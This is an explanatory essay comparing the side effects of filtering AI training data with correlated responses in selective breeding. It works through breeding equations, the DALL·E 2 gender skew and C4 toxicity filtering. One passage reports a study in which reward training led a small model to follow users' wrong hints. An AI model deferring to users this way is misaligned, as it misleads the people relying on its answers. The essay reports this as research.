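# Side Effects of Filtering Training Data Against Flagged Behaviors, Compared With Selective Breeding

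## Filtering training data and breeding animals: the comparison

Data filtering in machine learning means leaving some of the available material out of a model's training data. Developers filter to reduce computing costs, keep test questions out of the training data and remove junk. They also filter to keep a model from learning unwanted behavior, such as insulting people or writing insecure code. The behavior or content that a filter targets is called the flagged behavior. A filter can also change behaviors and abilities that it did not target, including some that nobody measured. These changes are its side effects.

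Breeders of animals and plants have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Charles Darwin noted in *On the Origin of Species* that pigeons with short beaks have small feet, and that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". He attributed this to mysterious laws of correlation. Geneticists have since explained much of this, and their theory estimates how much selection on one trait will change another. If developers know how a filter acts on the flagged behavior, can they similarly predict what happens to the behaviors nobody measured?

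### How models learn and where filters come in

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a broad collection of web pages, books and articles. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more probable. Fine-tuning is later training on a much smaller set of examples that developers choose to shape how the model behaves, such as sample conversations in which an assistant answers correctly and politely.

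In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating existing text. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studied a common version in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Training then makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below.

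A filter is a rule or classifier that determines which examples stay in the training set. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, split every such method into a score and a decision. The score can be a simple word count, or it can come from a classifier, a trained model that estimates, for example, how likely a page is to be toxic. A threshold on the score then determines whether an example is kept, and moving the threshold makes the filter stricter or looser. Pretraining datasets are too large to filter by hand. Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often start from, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, and developers typically run such material through a series of filters. Some methods remove lines from a document and keep the rest. Others, called data mixing, repeat some sources and reduce the share of others instead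 of deciding whether to keep each example.

The most familiar use of a filter is to remove documents before pretraining, but developers also leave things out later. They often have a model write several answers, use a judge to discard those that show the flagged behavior, and train the model on the rest. Unlike web pages, the remaining answers still come from a model that has the flagged behavior. Sometimes developers drop a whole component of training, such as a dataset or a set of reinforcement learning tasks, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4.8. This is imprecise because it also removes everything else in the component.

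Leaving an example out is different from training against it. A rejected document has no direct effect on the model, which may still learn the flagged behavior from something the filter missed. Training against a behavior requires examples of it. Soubki and colleagues suggest doing this in reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the amount of the unwanted trait in an answer, so each answer that shows the trait pushes the model away from it. Breeding has no real equivalent, because a breeder can decline to breed from a vicious dog but cannot use the dog to make the next litter gentler.

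To isolate a filter's effects, researchers need to compare models that are identical except that one was trained on the full text and the other on the filtered text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes this design, called Filtered Corpus Training. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet are lost". Researchers then tested whether the model could still tell grammatical sentences of that form from ungrammatical ones. This method works well if researchers know which side effect to test for, but it is expensive. Albalak and colleagues observe that few organizations can afford extensive experiments on large-scale data, and that many of those keep their findings to themselves. A theory that predicted side effects without a second training run would therefore be useful.

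### Selective breeding and correlated response

Selective breeding means choosing which animals or plants become parents. The breeder measures a trait, breeds the individuals with the most or least of it, and does the same with their offspring. The selection differential is the trait's average among the chosen parents minus its average in the whole population.

*Visualizing genetic constraints* (2013) uses height and weight to show how selecting for one trait can affect another. Suppose a breeder wants shorter animals and chooses parents by height alone. Short animals tend to be light, so the chosen parents will be lighter than the herd average as well as shorter. If the two traits share inherited causes, the offspring will also be lighter. Their lower weight is a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another.

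Whether the offspring are lighter depends on what caused the differences in the herd. Some animals are small because of their genes and some because they had less to eat, and only the genetic part passes on. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to additive genetic differences, which are the separate, average effects of the gene variants that parents pass on. If every difference in size came from the feed, heritability would be zero and breeding from the smallest animals would not make the offspring any smaller. Heritability describes one population in one set of conditions, so it can rise just because the farmer starts feeding all the animals alike.

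Genetic correlation measures how closely the inherited influences on two traits are associated, on a scale from -1 to 1. A breeder cannot determine it just by observing the traits in a herd, because the environment affects them too. Hunger, for example, can make the same animals both short and thin, producing a correlation unrelated to genes. The observed correlation can even have the opposite sign to the genetic one if environmental effects are strong enough and act against the genetic ones.

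One of the two main causes of genetic correlations is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. Zhang (2023) recounts in a review that theorists long assumed, with little data, that every gene affects every trait. Researchers have collected much more data in the past two decades, but pleiotropy is still hard to define and measure.

The other cause is linkage disequilibrium, in which certain gene variants occur together more often than chance would produce, usually because they sit close together on a chromosome and are inherited together. These correlations can be strong enough to complicate analysis. *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models* (2025) began with 41,594 variable positions in the genome and thinned out those whose correlation with another exceeded 0.94. Reproduction reshuffles genes and slowly separates linked variants, so a side effect caused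 by linkage can fade over the generations, while one caused by pleiotropy lasts as long as the breeder keeps selecting for the gene.

### Where the comparison fits

People compare AI training with natural selection more often than with selective breeding. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that breeding is the better analogy because developers choose the pretraining text and design the rewards, much as breeders control their animals' surroundings. The case is even stronger for filtering, because breeding and filtering both involve scoring candidates and keeping some of them.

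| | In breeding | In filtering | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The herd, flock or crop | All the candidate training examples | Close |
| Individual | One animal or plant | One document, or one answer written by a model | Close |
| Trait | A property of the animal, such as weight | A property of the example, and later a behavior of the model | Loose |
| Selection | The breeder keeps some animals as parents | The filter keeps the examples on one side of a threshold | Close |
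| Inheritance | Parents pass genes to offspring | Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the kept examples | Loose |
| Generation | Offspring replace parents, and the breeder selects again | Usually a single training run | Loose |

The comparison in the trait row is flawed because a breeder can weigh ewes and their lambs on the same scales, while a filter scores texts and the developer cares about what the model does. A text's score can differ from its effect on the model. For example, a pamphlet that warns pensioners about fraud may get a high score for fraud, though it does little to teach a model to commit it.

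Inheritance is a bigger problem for the comparison. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank calls the separation of selection from transmission the key to the breeder's equation, the basic rule for predicting how a herd will respond to selection. Selection concerns only which animals are kept, and the idea applies easily to documents. Transmission in breeding follows a biological rule, since each parent passes on half its genes in the same way every time. Training has no rule that regular. All the kept examples act on one shared set of weights, and what the model learns from one example can depend on the rest of the collection.

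A breeder watches a population change over many generations and can notice a side effect, such as falling weight, and correct for it. In most training, one model learns once from a filtered dataset, so there is no later round in which to correct side effects. A single model also provides no variation from which to calculate a correlation between two behaviors, as a breeder could between two traits in a herd.

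Some kinds of training do have rounds. In one, a model repeatedly writes answers, a judge discards some, and the model trains on the rest, so it goes through something like generations. Reinforcement learning also fits if the population is redefined. Soubki and colleagues treat every possible pair of prompt and answer as an individual, the model's probability of producing it as its frequency, and each training update as a generation. The Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to divide a change in an average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission, then holds exactly.

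Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) puts natural selection and many learning algorithms into one mathematical framework. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that Lande's equation, which extends the breeder's rule to several traits at once, has the form of gradient ascent, the method of repeated small uphill steps that machine learning also uses to improve a score. These connections give some reason to take the comparison seriously, but they are very general. *Direct From Darwin* calls the Price equation "tautological". Because the equation holds for any change, a developer cannot use it alone to predict which behavior a particular filter will disturb.

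### The missing measurement

To predict a filter's side effects, a developer would want something like a genetic correlation, but as of early December 2026 no study appears to have estimated one for a data filter. Breeders can estimate it by selecting on one trait and measuring the change in another, if they know the heritability of both. A rough equivalent would be to train a series of models under filters of different strictness, measure the flagged behavior and another behavior in each, and check whether the relation between the two holds for a filter outside the series. Several recent projects have done something close to this in different ways.

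Soubki and colleagues studied the side effects of a reward by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and they rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint on a separate test. Models whose hints had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time did not, and neither did models trained without hints. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so the habit appeared only where following the hint brought more reward than guessing. The Price equation accounted for the change to within 0.033 in every condition. But the calculation compares the model before and after each update, so it explains a change that has already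 happened, and the paper does not present it as a forecast.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, also in reinforcement learning.

A five-week project on LessWrong, *value dynamics*, used an actual filter. It gave two small models a tendency toward risky gambles or insecure code, then had them write six answers to each prompt. A judge kept two of the six, the model trained on those, and the cycle repeated. Two first-round measurements, how much the answers varied and how closely the judge's preferences tracked the value in question, predicted where the value would end up with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. This is probably the closest anyone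 has come to a breeder's forecast for filtered data. But the forecast uses a correlation measured in the answers the judge saw, much as a breeder might measure one between visible traits in a herd. It does not isolate the part of that correlation that training passes on.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies that part. A behavioral coupling is a pair of behaviors where fine-tuning a model to show one also brings out the other. The researchers create a coupling by training a model on documents about a fictitious character who has both behaviors. They then fine-tune the model on one behavior and test for the other. This closely resembles genetic correlation because the link comes from the model's own learning. However, the experiment adds a behavior instead of filtering out examples of it, and removing examples of one behavior would not necessarily suppress the other.

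## How breeders calculate changes in traits they did not select

Breeders have the measurement that AI developers lack. Before any mating, they can use it in a short formula to estimate how much selection on one trait will change another. The formula builds on a simpler rule that predicts the change in the selected trait.

### From the chosen parents to their offspring

The breeder's equation gives the expected change in a trait after one generation of selection:

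R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, R is the response, which is the average of the offspring minus the average of the parents' whole generation. h² is the heritability, and S is the selection differential. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter of Walsh and Lynch's textbook on selection, elements of the equation appear in Karl Pearson's work of 1903, and Jay Lush popularized it in 1937.

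Suppose a herd averages 30 on a trait with a heritability (h²) of 0.3, and a breeder picks five parents that average 37. The selection differential (S) is 7, so the expected response is h²S = 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, and the offspring should average 32.1. The offspring lose most of the parents' advantage because much of it came from good conditions, which the parents cannot pass on. The advantage they pass on depends on their breeding values, the combined average effects of their gene variants. The best estimate of an animal's breeding value is h² times its difference from the herd average, and averaging these estimates over all the parents gives h²S.

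The expected response also depends on how many offspring each parent leaves. In the textbook's version of this example, the best parent leaves one offspring and the two weakest leave five each. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers S to 4.7 and the expected response to 1.41, so a breeder who ignored family size would overestimate the response by half. The same correction makes sense for training data that repeats some documents, since one that appears five times should count five times.

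S depends on how much the trait varies in the population, so it is a poor measure of how strictly the breeder selected. Breeders therefore divide S by σ_P, the standard deviation of the trait as measured, to get the selection intensity, i. If the trait follows a normal distribution, i depends only on the fraction kept. It is 1.27 when breeders keep the best 25 percent and 2.06 when they keep the best 5 percent.

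A breeder may keep only the best few animals, but a filter against a flagged behavior usually discards a small part of the data and keeps the rest. If the worst 5 percent average 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, the remaining 95 percent average about 0.11 standard deviations above it (0.05 × 2.06 / 0.95). Removing the worst 5 percent is therefore about 19 times weaker, as selection, than keeping only the best 5 percent.

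### The correlated response

Call the selected trait X and the other trait Y. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, derives the change in Y in a few steps. The response in X equals i · h_X · σ_AX, where h_X is the square root of X's heritability and σ_AX is the standard deviation of its breeding values. For every unit by which the breeding values for X rise, those for Y change on average by r_G · σ_AY / σ_AX, where r_G is the genetic correlation. Multiplying the two expressions cancels σ_AX. Since σ_AY equals h_Y · σ_PY, the result is:

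CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_PY

CR_Y is the correlated response in Y, h_Y is the square root of Y's heritability, and σ_PY is the standard deviation of Y as measured.

A breeder might select for calmness in a herd where calm animals tend to inherit slower growth. If both heritabilities are 0.25, then h_X and h_Y are both 0.5. With a genetic correlation of -0.5, keeping the calmest 5 percent changes growth by 2.06 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (-0.5), or -0.26 standard deviations.

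| Selection on calmness | Intensity | Change in calmness | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the calmest 5% | 2.06 | +0.52 | -0.26 |
| Remove the least calm 5% | 0.11 | +0.027 | -0.014 |

*Changes are in standard deviations of each trait, after one generation.*

Growth falls by half as much as calmness rises in both rows. The strictness of selection changes the size of both effects but not their ratio, which depends only on the genetic correlation and the two heritabilities. If filtering worked the same way, loosening the filter would shrink the side effect and the effect on the flagged behavior by the same proportion.

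The formula uses the genetic correlation between the traits, and the correlation observed in the herd is a poor substitute. Walsh gives the example of two traits with heritabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, where selecting on the first also leaves the chosen parents 5 units above average in the second. In the offspring, the second trait could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the genetic correlation, so breeders can't rely on multiplying 5 by 0.3 to predict a rise of 1.5.

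The observed correlation, r_P, combines a genetic part and an environmental part:

r_P = r_G · h_X · h_Y + r_E · √((1 - h_X²)(1 - h_Y²))

r_E is the correlation between everything else that affects the two traits, mainly the animals' surroundings. In the calmness example, the genetic part is -0.125. If good feed made animals calmer and bigger, with an r_E of 0.5, the environmental part would be +0.375 and the observed correlation +0.25. A breeder who saw that calmer animals grew faster and selected for calmness would get slower-growing offspring.

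Breeders estimate the genetic correlation by comparing relatives. For example, they check whether calm parents have fast-growing offspring and whether fast-growing parents have calm offspring. A parent passes on half its genes, so the covariance between one trait in a parent and the other in its offspring is half the genetic covariance. This comparison removes much of the effect of feed and housing on a single animal, but surroundings that relatives share can still bias the estimate.

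The theory also covers selection on a stand-in for the trait the breeder wants to change. Bulls give no milk, so a breeder who wants more milk can choose bulls whose sisters milk well. With one full sister as the guide, the response is half what it would be if breeders could measure the bulls directly. Similarly, a text's score and a model's behavior need not be the same trait. But the theory requires a stable, linear relation between the two, which may not hold in training.

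### Rare behaviors and the normal curve

Weight and height are often approximately normally distributed because many genes and environmental conditions each have a small effect. Flagged behavior in a large text collection usually has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Most documents contain none of it, a few contain some, and even fewer contain a great deal.

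The standard figures for selection intensity assume that scores follow a normal curve, so they are wrong for a rare flagged behavior. Suppose one document in a thousand shows the behavior and scores 1, while all the others score 0. The standard deviation is about 0.032. Removing every flagged document lowers the average by 0.001, or about 0.032 standard deviations, which is the selection intensity. The normal curve gives only 0.0034 for removing the worst thousandth, roughly a ninth of the true figure. A developer can avoid this error by calculating the intensity from the actual scores.

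Non-linearity is harder to fix. The breeder's equation works only if the offspring's average value changes linearly with the parents' value. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* shows that when this relationship is curved, two groups of parents with the same average can have offspring with different averages. A group of middling parents may have better or worse offspring than a mixture of very good and very poor ones, so S is no longer enough to predict the response.

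One filter could remove a few vile documents and another could remove many mildly rude ones, with both lowering the average toxicity score by the same amount. The selection differential, S, would then be equal for both filters, so the breeder's equation would give them the same effect. But we have little reason to expect a language model to respond identically to both.

*An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* shows that the relation is guaranteed to be linear if breeding values and environmental effects are both normally distributed, and that the same condition applies to the version for several traits. If traits are strongly non-normal, the response to selection can depend on details of the underlying genes that breeders cannot easily measure.

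### Many traits at once

Selection rarely acts on one trait alone. Parents chosen for high yield may also be taller, and tall plants may leave fewer seeds. Russell Lande published an equation for this situation in 1979, and he and Stevan Arnold developed it in 1983 as a way to measure selection on correlated traits:

Δz = Gβ, with β = P⁻¹S

Δz lists the expected change in each trait's average, and S now lists each trait's selection differential. P is a matrix, or table, for the traits as measured. Its diagonal entries are the traits' variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations. Its other entries are covariances, each of which is the correlation between two traits multiplied by both their standard deviations. G is the same kind of matrix for breeding values. P⁻¹ is the inverse of P, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of dividing by a number. With only one trait,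 the equation reduces to R = h²S.

β is the selection gradient. For each trait, it gives the change in an individual's relative number of offspring when that trait rises by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same. It separates the traits that selection acts on from those that merely accompany them.

Walsh works an example with two traits. The chosen parents are 10 units above average in the first and 10 below in the second:

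- P has variances of 20 and 40 and a covariance of -10.
- G has variances of 20 and 10 and a covariance of 5.
- β = P⁻¹S comes to 3/7 for the first trait and -1/7 for the second.
- The first trait changes by 20 × 3/7 - 5 × 1/7 = 7.86.
- The second changes by 5 × 3/7 - 10 × 1/7 = 0.71.

The parents were well below average in the second trait, but their offspring should be slightly above average. Selection on the first trait raises the second by more than selection against the second lowers it, so a breeder who looked only at the parents would predict a change in the wrong direction.

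Walsh also applies the equation to published estimates for a crop's oil content, protein content and yield. He supposes that the selected plants have 10 units less oil than average, 10 more units of protein and 100 more units of yield. The full equation predicts that oil will fall by 13.6 and protein will rise by 12.3, compared with 4.5 and 2.7 when each trait is treated separately. The gradient for protein is negative, which means that selection was working against protein and the predicted rise comes from its links to the other traits.

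In another of Walsh's examples, two traits have a genetic correlation of exactly 1, so any animal with genes for more of one also has genes for a matching amount of the other. Selection favors the first trait and opposes the second, and the two effects cancel, so neither trait changes.

Researchers can also use the equation to work out what selection produced a known change. Walsh compares two imaginary soybean populations, one with 10 units more oil and 5 less yield than the other. With the G he assumes, the gradient is 0.5 for oil and 0 for yield, so the entire yield difference is a side effect of selection on oil. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* used this method on real breeding material to separate direct from indirect selection.

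Breeders can forecast a change in a trait they did not select only if the trait has a row in G, which requires someone to have recorded it in a set of relatives. If selection also acts on an unrecorded trait, the calculated selection gradients are wrong, which can make forecasts for recorded traits inaccurate too. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* warns that there is generally no sign of this problem before an experiment begins. Some researchers hope to build a counterpart of G from the gradients that training computes, but even a perfect one would leave a developer with the same difficulty for unmeasured behaviors.

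### A forecast for low-methane cattle

The genetic correlation is usually the least certain number in these calculations. Fish farmers, for example, breed for fast growth and assume that fast-growing fish also need less feed per kilogram gained, but nobody knows how strong the link is. *The genetic correlation between feed conversion ratio and growth rate* (Besson, Komen and colleagues, 2020) examines the effects of this uncertainty by simulating a sea bass breeding program that keeps the best 5 percent of 4,000 fish, with genetic correlations from 0 to -0.8 in steps of 0.01.

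Growth improved by the same amount under every assumed correlation, but the saving in feed depended entirely on which correlation was assumed. Faster growth lets a farm raise more fish in a year, which uses more feed overall. Selecting for growth alone increased the farm's nutrient pollution when the correlation was between 0 and -0.27, and reduced it when the correlation was more strongly negative. Farmers do not know the correlation, so they cannot tell in advance whether selecting for growth will help or harm the surrounding water.

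Nguyen, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues (2026), in *Optimisation of selection for methane mitigation by integrating production traits*, made a similar forecast from real animals. Cattle produce methane as they digest, and breeding from low-methane animals could reduce it. The data came from 359 beef steers on one Scottish research farm, in experiments from five years. The researchers had methane measurements for 287 of the steers. Each of these spent three days in a sealed chamber, and only the last two days' measurements were used. The data also included feed intake, daily weight gain, carcass weight and genotypes.

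Methane production was quite heritable, at 0.56. Its genetic correlation with daily gain was 0.58, which is a problem for farmers who want less methane and faster growth. Its genetic correlation with feed intake was 0.88, so cattle that inherit low methane production mostly seem to inherit a small appetite too.

The researchers then calculated what would happen if breeders selected the best 10 percent for low methane. In one generation, methane would fall by 20.59 percent, daily gain by 9.67 percent and feed intake by 10.70 percent. Nobody bred the next generation to check these predictions, and these animals could not have been its parents because steers are castrated.

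The forecast for daily gain depends heavily on the genetic correlation between methane and gain, which is poorly known. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 1.00, or from almost no link to a perfect one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with observed correlations instead of genetic ones, which lowered the correlation between methane and gain from 0.58 to 0.22. The predicted fall in daily gain shrank to 2.95 percent, with an interval that includes zero.

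The simple formula gives results similar to the published figures. With the study's estimates of heritability and genetic variation, it predicts that daily gain falls by about 7.3 percent if the correlation is 0.58 and 2.8 percent if it is 0.22. The results need not match exactly, because the study's model also used feed intake and carcass weight to estimate each animal's breeding value.

A breeder who knows about a side effect can choose animals in a way that limits it. The researchers calculated residual methane, the part of an animal's breeding value for methane that its breeding values for daily gain and carcass weight do not account for. Selecting on residual methane would cut methane by 13.68 percent, about a third less than direct selection would, with little expected change in gain or carcass weight. This method protects only the traits included in the calculation. The researchers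 also expect smaller responses on ordinary farms, where conditions vary more and breeders have goals besides reducing methane.

### How selection changes the correlations

A genetic correlation can come from pleiotropy or from linkage disequilibrium, and the formula gives the same forecast for the next generation in both cases. Later generations can differ because recombination, the reshuffling of genes in reproduction, breaks up only linkage disequilibrium. If the genes are on different chromosomes, random mating halves the association every generation. If they are so close together that recombination separates them only 1 percent of the time, halving it takes about 69 generations.

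Selection also creates new associations between traits. If a breeder adds up each plant's scores for yield and disease resistance and keeps the plants with the highest totals, a plant with mediocre resistance is kept only if its yield is outstanding, and vice versa. High yield will therefore occur with low resistance more often among the chosen plants than it did in the whole field, even though the effects of each gene are the same.

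The same thing happens among the many genes behind a single trait. A selected animal that lacks one favorable variant probably has others that make up for it. Selection therefore creates a negative association between favorable variants, called negative linkage disequilibrium, which reduces the genetic variation in the selected trait and slows progress in the next round of selection. Michael Bulmer described this in 1971, and geneticists call it the Bulmer effect. Recombination removes part of the association in each generation, but continued selection restores it.

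How much this matters depends on how the breeder combines several goals. The breeder can select on an index, which is a weighted sum of the traits, as in the yield and resistance example. Alternatively, the breeder can use independent culling, setting a minimum for each trait and rejecting every individual that misses any of them. Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling*, simulated both methods for 20 cycles of crop breeding. Each cycle began with 5,000 plants and kept 50 as parents. The same 10,000 gene positions controlled both traits, which had a starting genetic correlation of -0.5, so improving one tended to worsen the other.

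Both methods strengthened the unfavorable correlation, and the index did so faster. When the accuracy of estimated breeding values (their correlation with the true values) was 0.3, the unfavorable correlation grew by 9 percent under culling and 17 percent under the index. When accuracy was 0.99, it grew by 29 and 64 percent. The two methods improved the crop by about the same amount and changed the frequencies of gene variants to a similar extent, so they differed mainly in which variants ended up together. Batista and colleagues point out that selection itself may have produced part of a correlation that survives many generations, which breeders often take as evidence of pleiotropy.

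A data filter resembles a culling level. It rejects any document on the wrong side of the threshold, however good the document is in other ways, so it can remove a careful history of a massacre because it quotes hate speech. An index would let the history's accuracy make up for its toxicity score. A developer who runs several filters in a row does much the same as the simulated breeders, who culled first on one trait and then on the other.

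In the simulation, culling did almost as well as the index only when the thresholds were carefully chosen. When breeders kept 10 percent of the plants for each trait, the index was 10 percent more efficient at turning genetic variation into progress if the traits were equally important, and 310 percent more efficient if one mattered five times as much. In the second case, the best culling plan kept 99 percent of the plants at the stage that tested the less important trait.

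Selection alters the correlations between traits, so an estimate of G goes out of date. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, writes that the starting variances are usually good enough to predict a few generations, but have essentially no predictive power after gene frequencies have changed a lot. The breeder's equation also strictly applies only to a population that has not been selected before, because associations left over from earlier selection can shift the average as they decay, even without further selection. Training data rarely meets that condition, because most web text has already been through several filters when a developer adds another.

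## Traits that occur together in the data a filter removes

Some of a filter's side effects are present in the data before training starts, because the examples it removes usually differ from the rest in more than the flagged property. If the insulting posts on a forum are mostly about football, a filter against insults will also leave fewer posts about football. Developers can calculate this change exactly without training a model or knowing an equivalent of the genetic correlations used in selective breeding.

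### How far the data moves

The calculation starts from an identity that George Price worked out in London and that forms the selection half of the Price equation. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, applied it to gene frequencies, but it holds for any trait Y:

Δȳ = Cov(w, y) / w̄

Here Δȳ is the change in Y's average, w is the number of copies or offspring each individual contributes to the next population, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, y), is positive if individuals with more of Y tend to contribute more copies or offspring. *The Price equation program* (2018) shows that the covariance term gives the entire change if individuals keep their own trait values. This condition holds for filtering, because a filter doesn't alter the documents it keeps. Lambs differ from their parents, so a sheep breeder also needs to know the trait's heritability.

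Price gave an example outside genetics that closely resembles filtering. Suppose students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and the course does not change anyone's IQ. The identity then gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter the course and those who complete it.

A filter sets w to 1 for each example it keeps and 0 for each one it removes. Let q be the share of examples removed, and let μ be the average of Y over all examples, μ_R the average over the removed ones, and μ_K the average over the kept ones.

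- The average of w is 1 - q.
- The covariance is (1 - q)μ_K - (1 - q)μ.
- Dividing the covariance by 1 - q leaves μ_K - μ, which is the shift in the data's average.
- The overall average, μ, equals qμ_R + (1 - q)μ_K. Solving this for μ_K and subtracting μ gives the shift formula:

μ_K - μ = q(μ - μ_R) / (1 - q)

Suppose 10 percent of the forum's posts are about football, but 40 percent of the insulting ones are. A filter that removes 5 percent of posts, all of them insulting, changes football's share by 0.05 × (0.10 - 0.40) / 0.95, or -1.6 percentage points, leaving it at 8.4 percent.

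Unlike the breeder's equation, the shift formula does not need a straight-line relation between parents and offspring. It also works for traits nobody thought of when the filter ran, provided the developer kept the removed examples and can count how often the trait appears.

A filter that removes little data cannot make a common trait much rarer. If half of all examples have the trait and the filter removes 5 percent of the data, about 47.4 percent of what remains will still have it even if every removed example did. But the same filter could remove every example of a rare trait, such as a dialect that appears in one document in a thousand, and the dialect's share of the data would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

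### DALL·E 2 and the missing women

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2022 with DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from the training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It trained a classifier for each category, starting with a few hundred examples of images that belonged in the category and images that did not. It then set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant removing many good ones, because teaching a model something later is much easier than removing something it has already learned. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

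To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, another of its image models, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But when prompted with "a ceo", it produced images of almost only men, while the unfiltered model produced more men than women.

The classifiers had looked only at the images, so the captions provided a separate check on what the filters had removed. OpenAI counted words such as "parent", "woman" and "kid" in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent. If frequency here means the share of captions containing the word, the shift formula implies that "woman" was about 3.7 times as common in the removed captions as in the whole dataset, and "man" about 2.1 times as common. The filters therefore removed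 pictures of people more often than other pictures.

These falls barely change the balance between the sexes in the captions. If there were 100 captions with each word, the filters would leave 86 with "woman" and 94 with "man", so women's share would fall from 50 percent to about 48 percent. OpenAI gave no percentages for the images of chief executives, but they went from a majority of men to almost only men, which is a far larger change than two points.

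Training probably enlarged a modest difference in the data. The filters might instead have removed female executives at a much higher rate than other women, and OpenAI did not publish counts for that group. But if 40 percent of the pictures of executives showed women and the filters removed 6 percent of the men, they would have had to remove about 93 percent of the women to leave a collection that was 95 percent male.

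OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example was a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the weight of each remaining dog picture restores the balance.

For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier gave an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, OpenAI gave that image a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, because images like it had become four times scarcer. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, so it picked up only the broad categories that had lost images. A more powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rule.

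In Price's terms, the filter alone gives each image a w of 0 or 1, and the weights allow other values. The explicit images still have a w of 0, but the harmless images most like them now count for more, which brings the covariance between w and gender close to zero. OpenAI did not have to specify gender because the classifier identified the affected categories, whereas cattle breeders who want less methane without slower growth have to include growth in their calculation.

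With reweighting, filtering lowered one word's frequency by 1 percent and raised the other's by 1 percent. OpenAI's post lists the words and their old figures in conflicting orders, but it probably means that the fall for "woman" shrank from 14 percent to 1 percent, while "man" went from a 6 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. Either way, the gap narrowed from eight points to two. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and on the prompts where OpenAI had found bias, the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

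Reweighting has a drawback when few images of some kind remain, because each one must then be given a large weight. OpenAI found in the same project that its models tended to reproduce images that had many near-duplicates in the training data. Large weights could plausibly cause similar copying.

For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower filters for particular categories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This left more training data and reduced the bias against drawing women. In early trials, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be white, young and female. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the old filters, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the new ones.

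### Toxicity filters, dialect and identity

Text filters have also removed more text by or about some groups of people than others. In an early example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, dropped pages containing any word on a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs, a method that also catches harmless uses of those words. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4 in 2021 and linked its filtering to a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. Dodge and colleagues also found that only 0.07 percent of C4's documents were in African American English, though that figure alone does not show how much the word list contributed and how much such documents were already scarce.

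In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 again and trained models on the result. They used Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85 percent of C4, a threshold of 0.1 left 57 percent, and 0.05 left 22 percent. Only about 0.6 percent of C4's documents score 0.5 or higher, so even the loosest filter removed about 25 times as many documents as reach that score.

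The filters reduced toxicity. Each model continued a set of harmless openings, 25 times per opening. The model trained on all of C4 produced at least one toxic continuation for 44 percent of the openings, compared with 28 percent for the model trained with the loosest filter and 17 percent for the model trained with the strictest.

Welbl and colleagues looked for side effects of filtering by measuring loss, a model's average error in predicting text, on writing by and about different groups. The unfiltered model had nearly equal losses on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised both losses, but more for female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, so filtering did more than worsen the model's existing weaknesses. It also widened an existing gap on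 tweets, where the unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 for African American English and 4.77 for white-aligned English.

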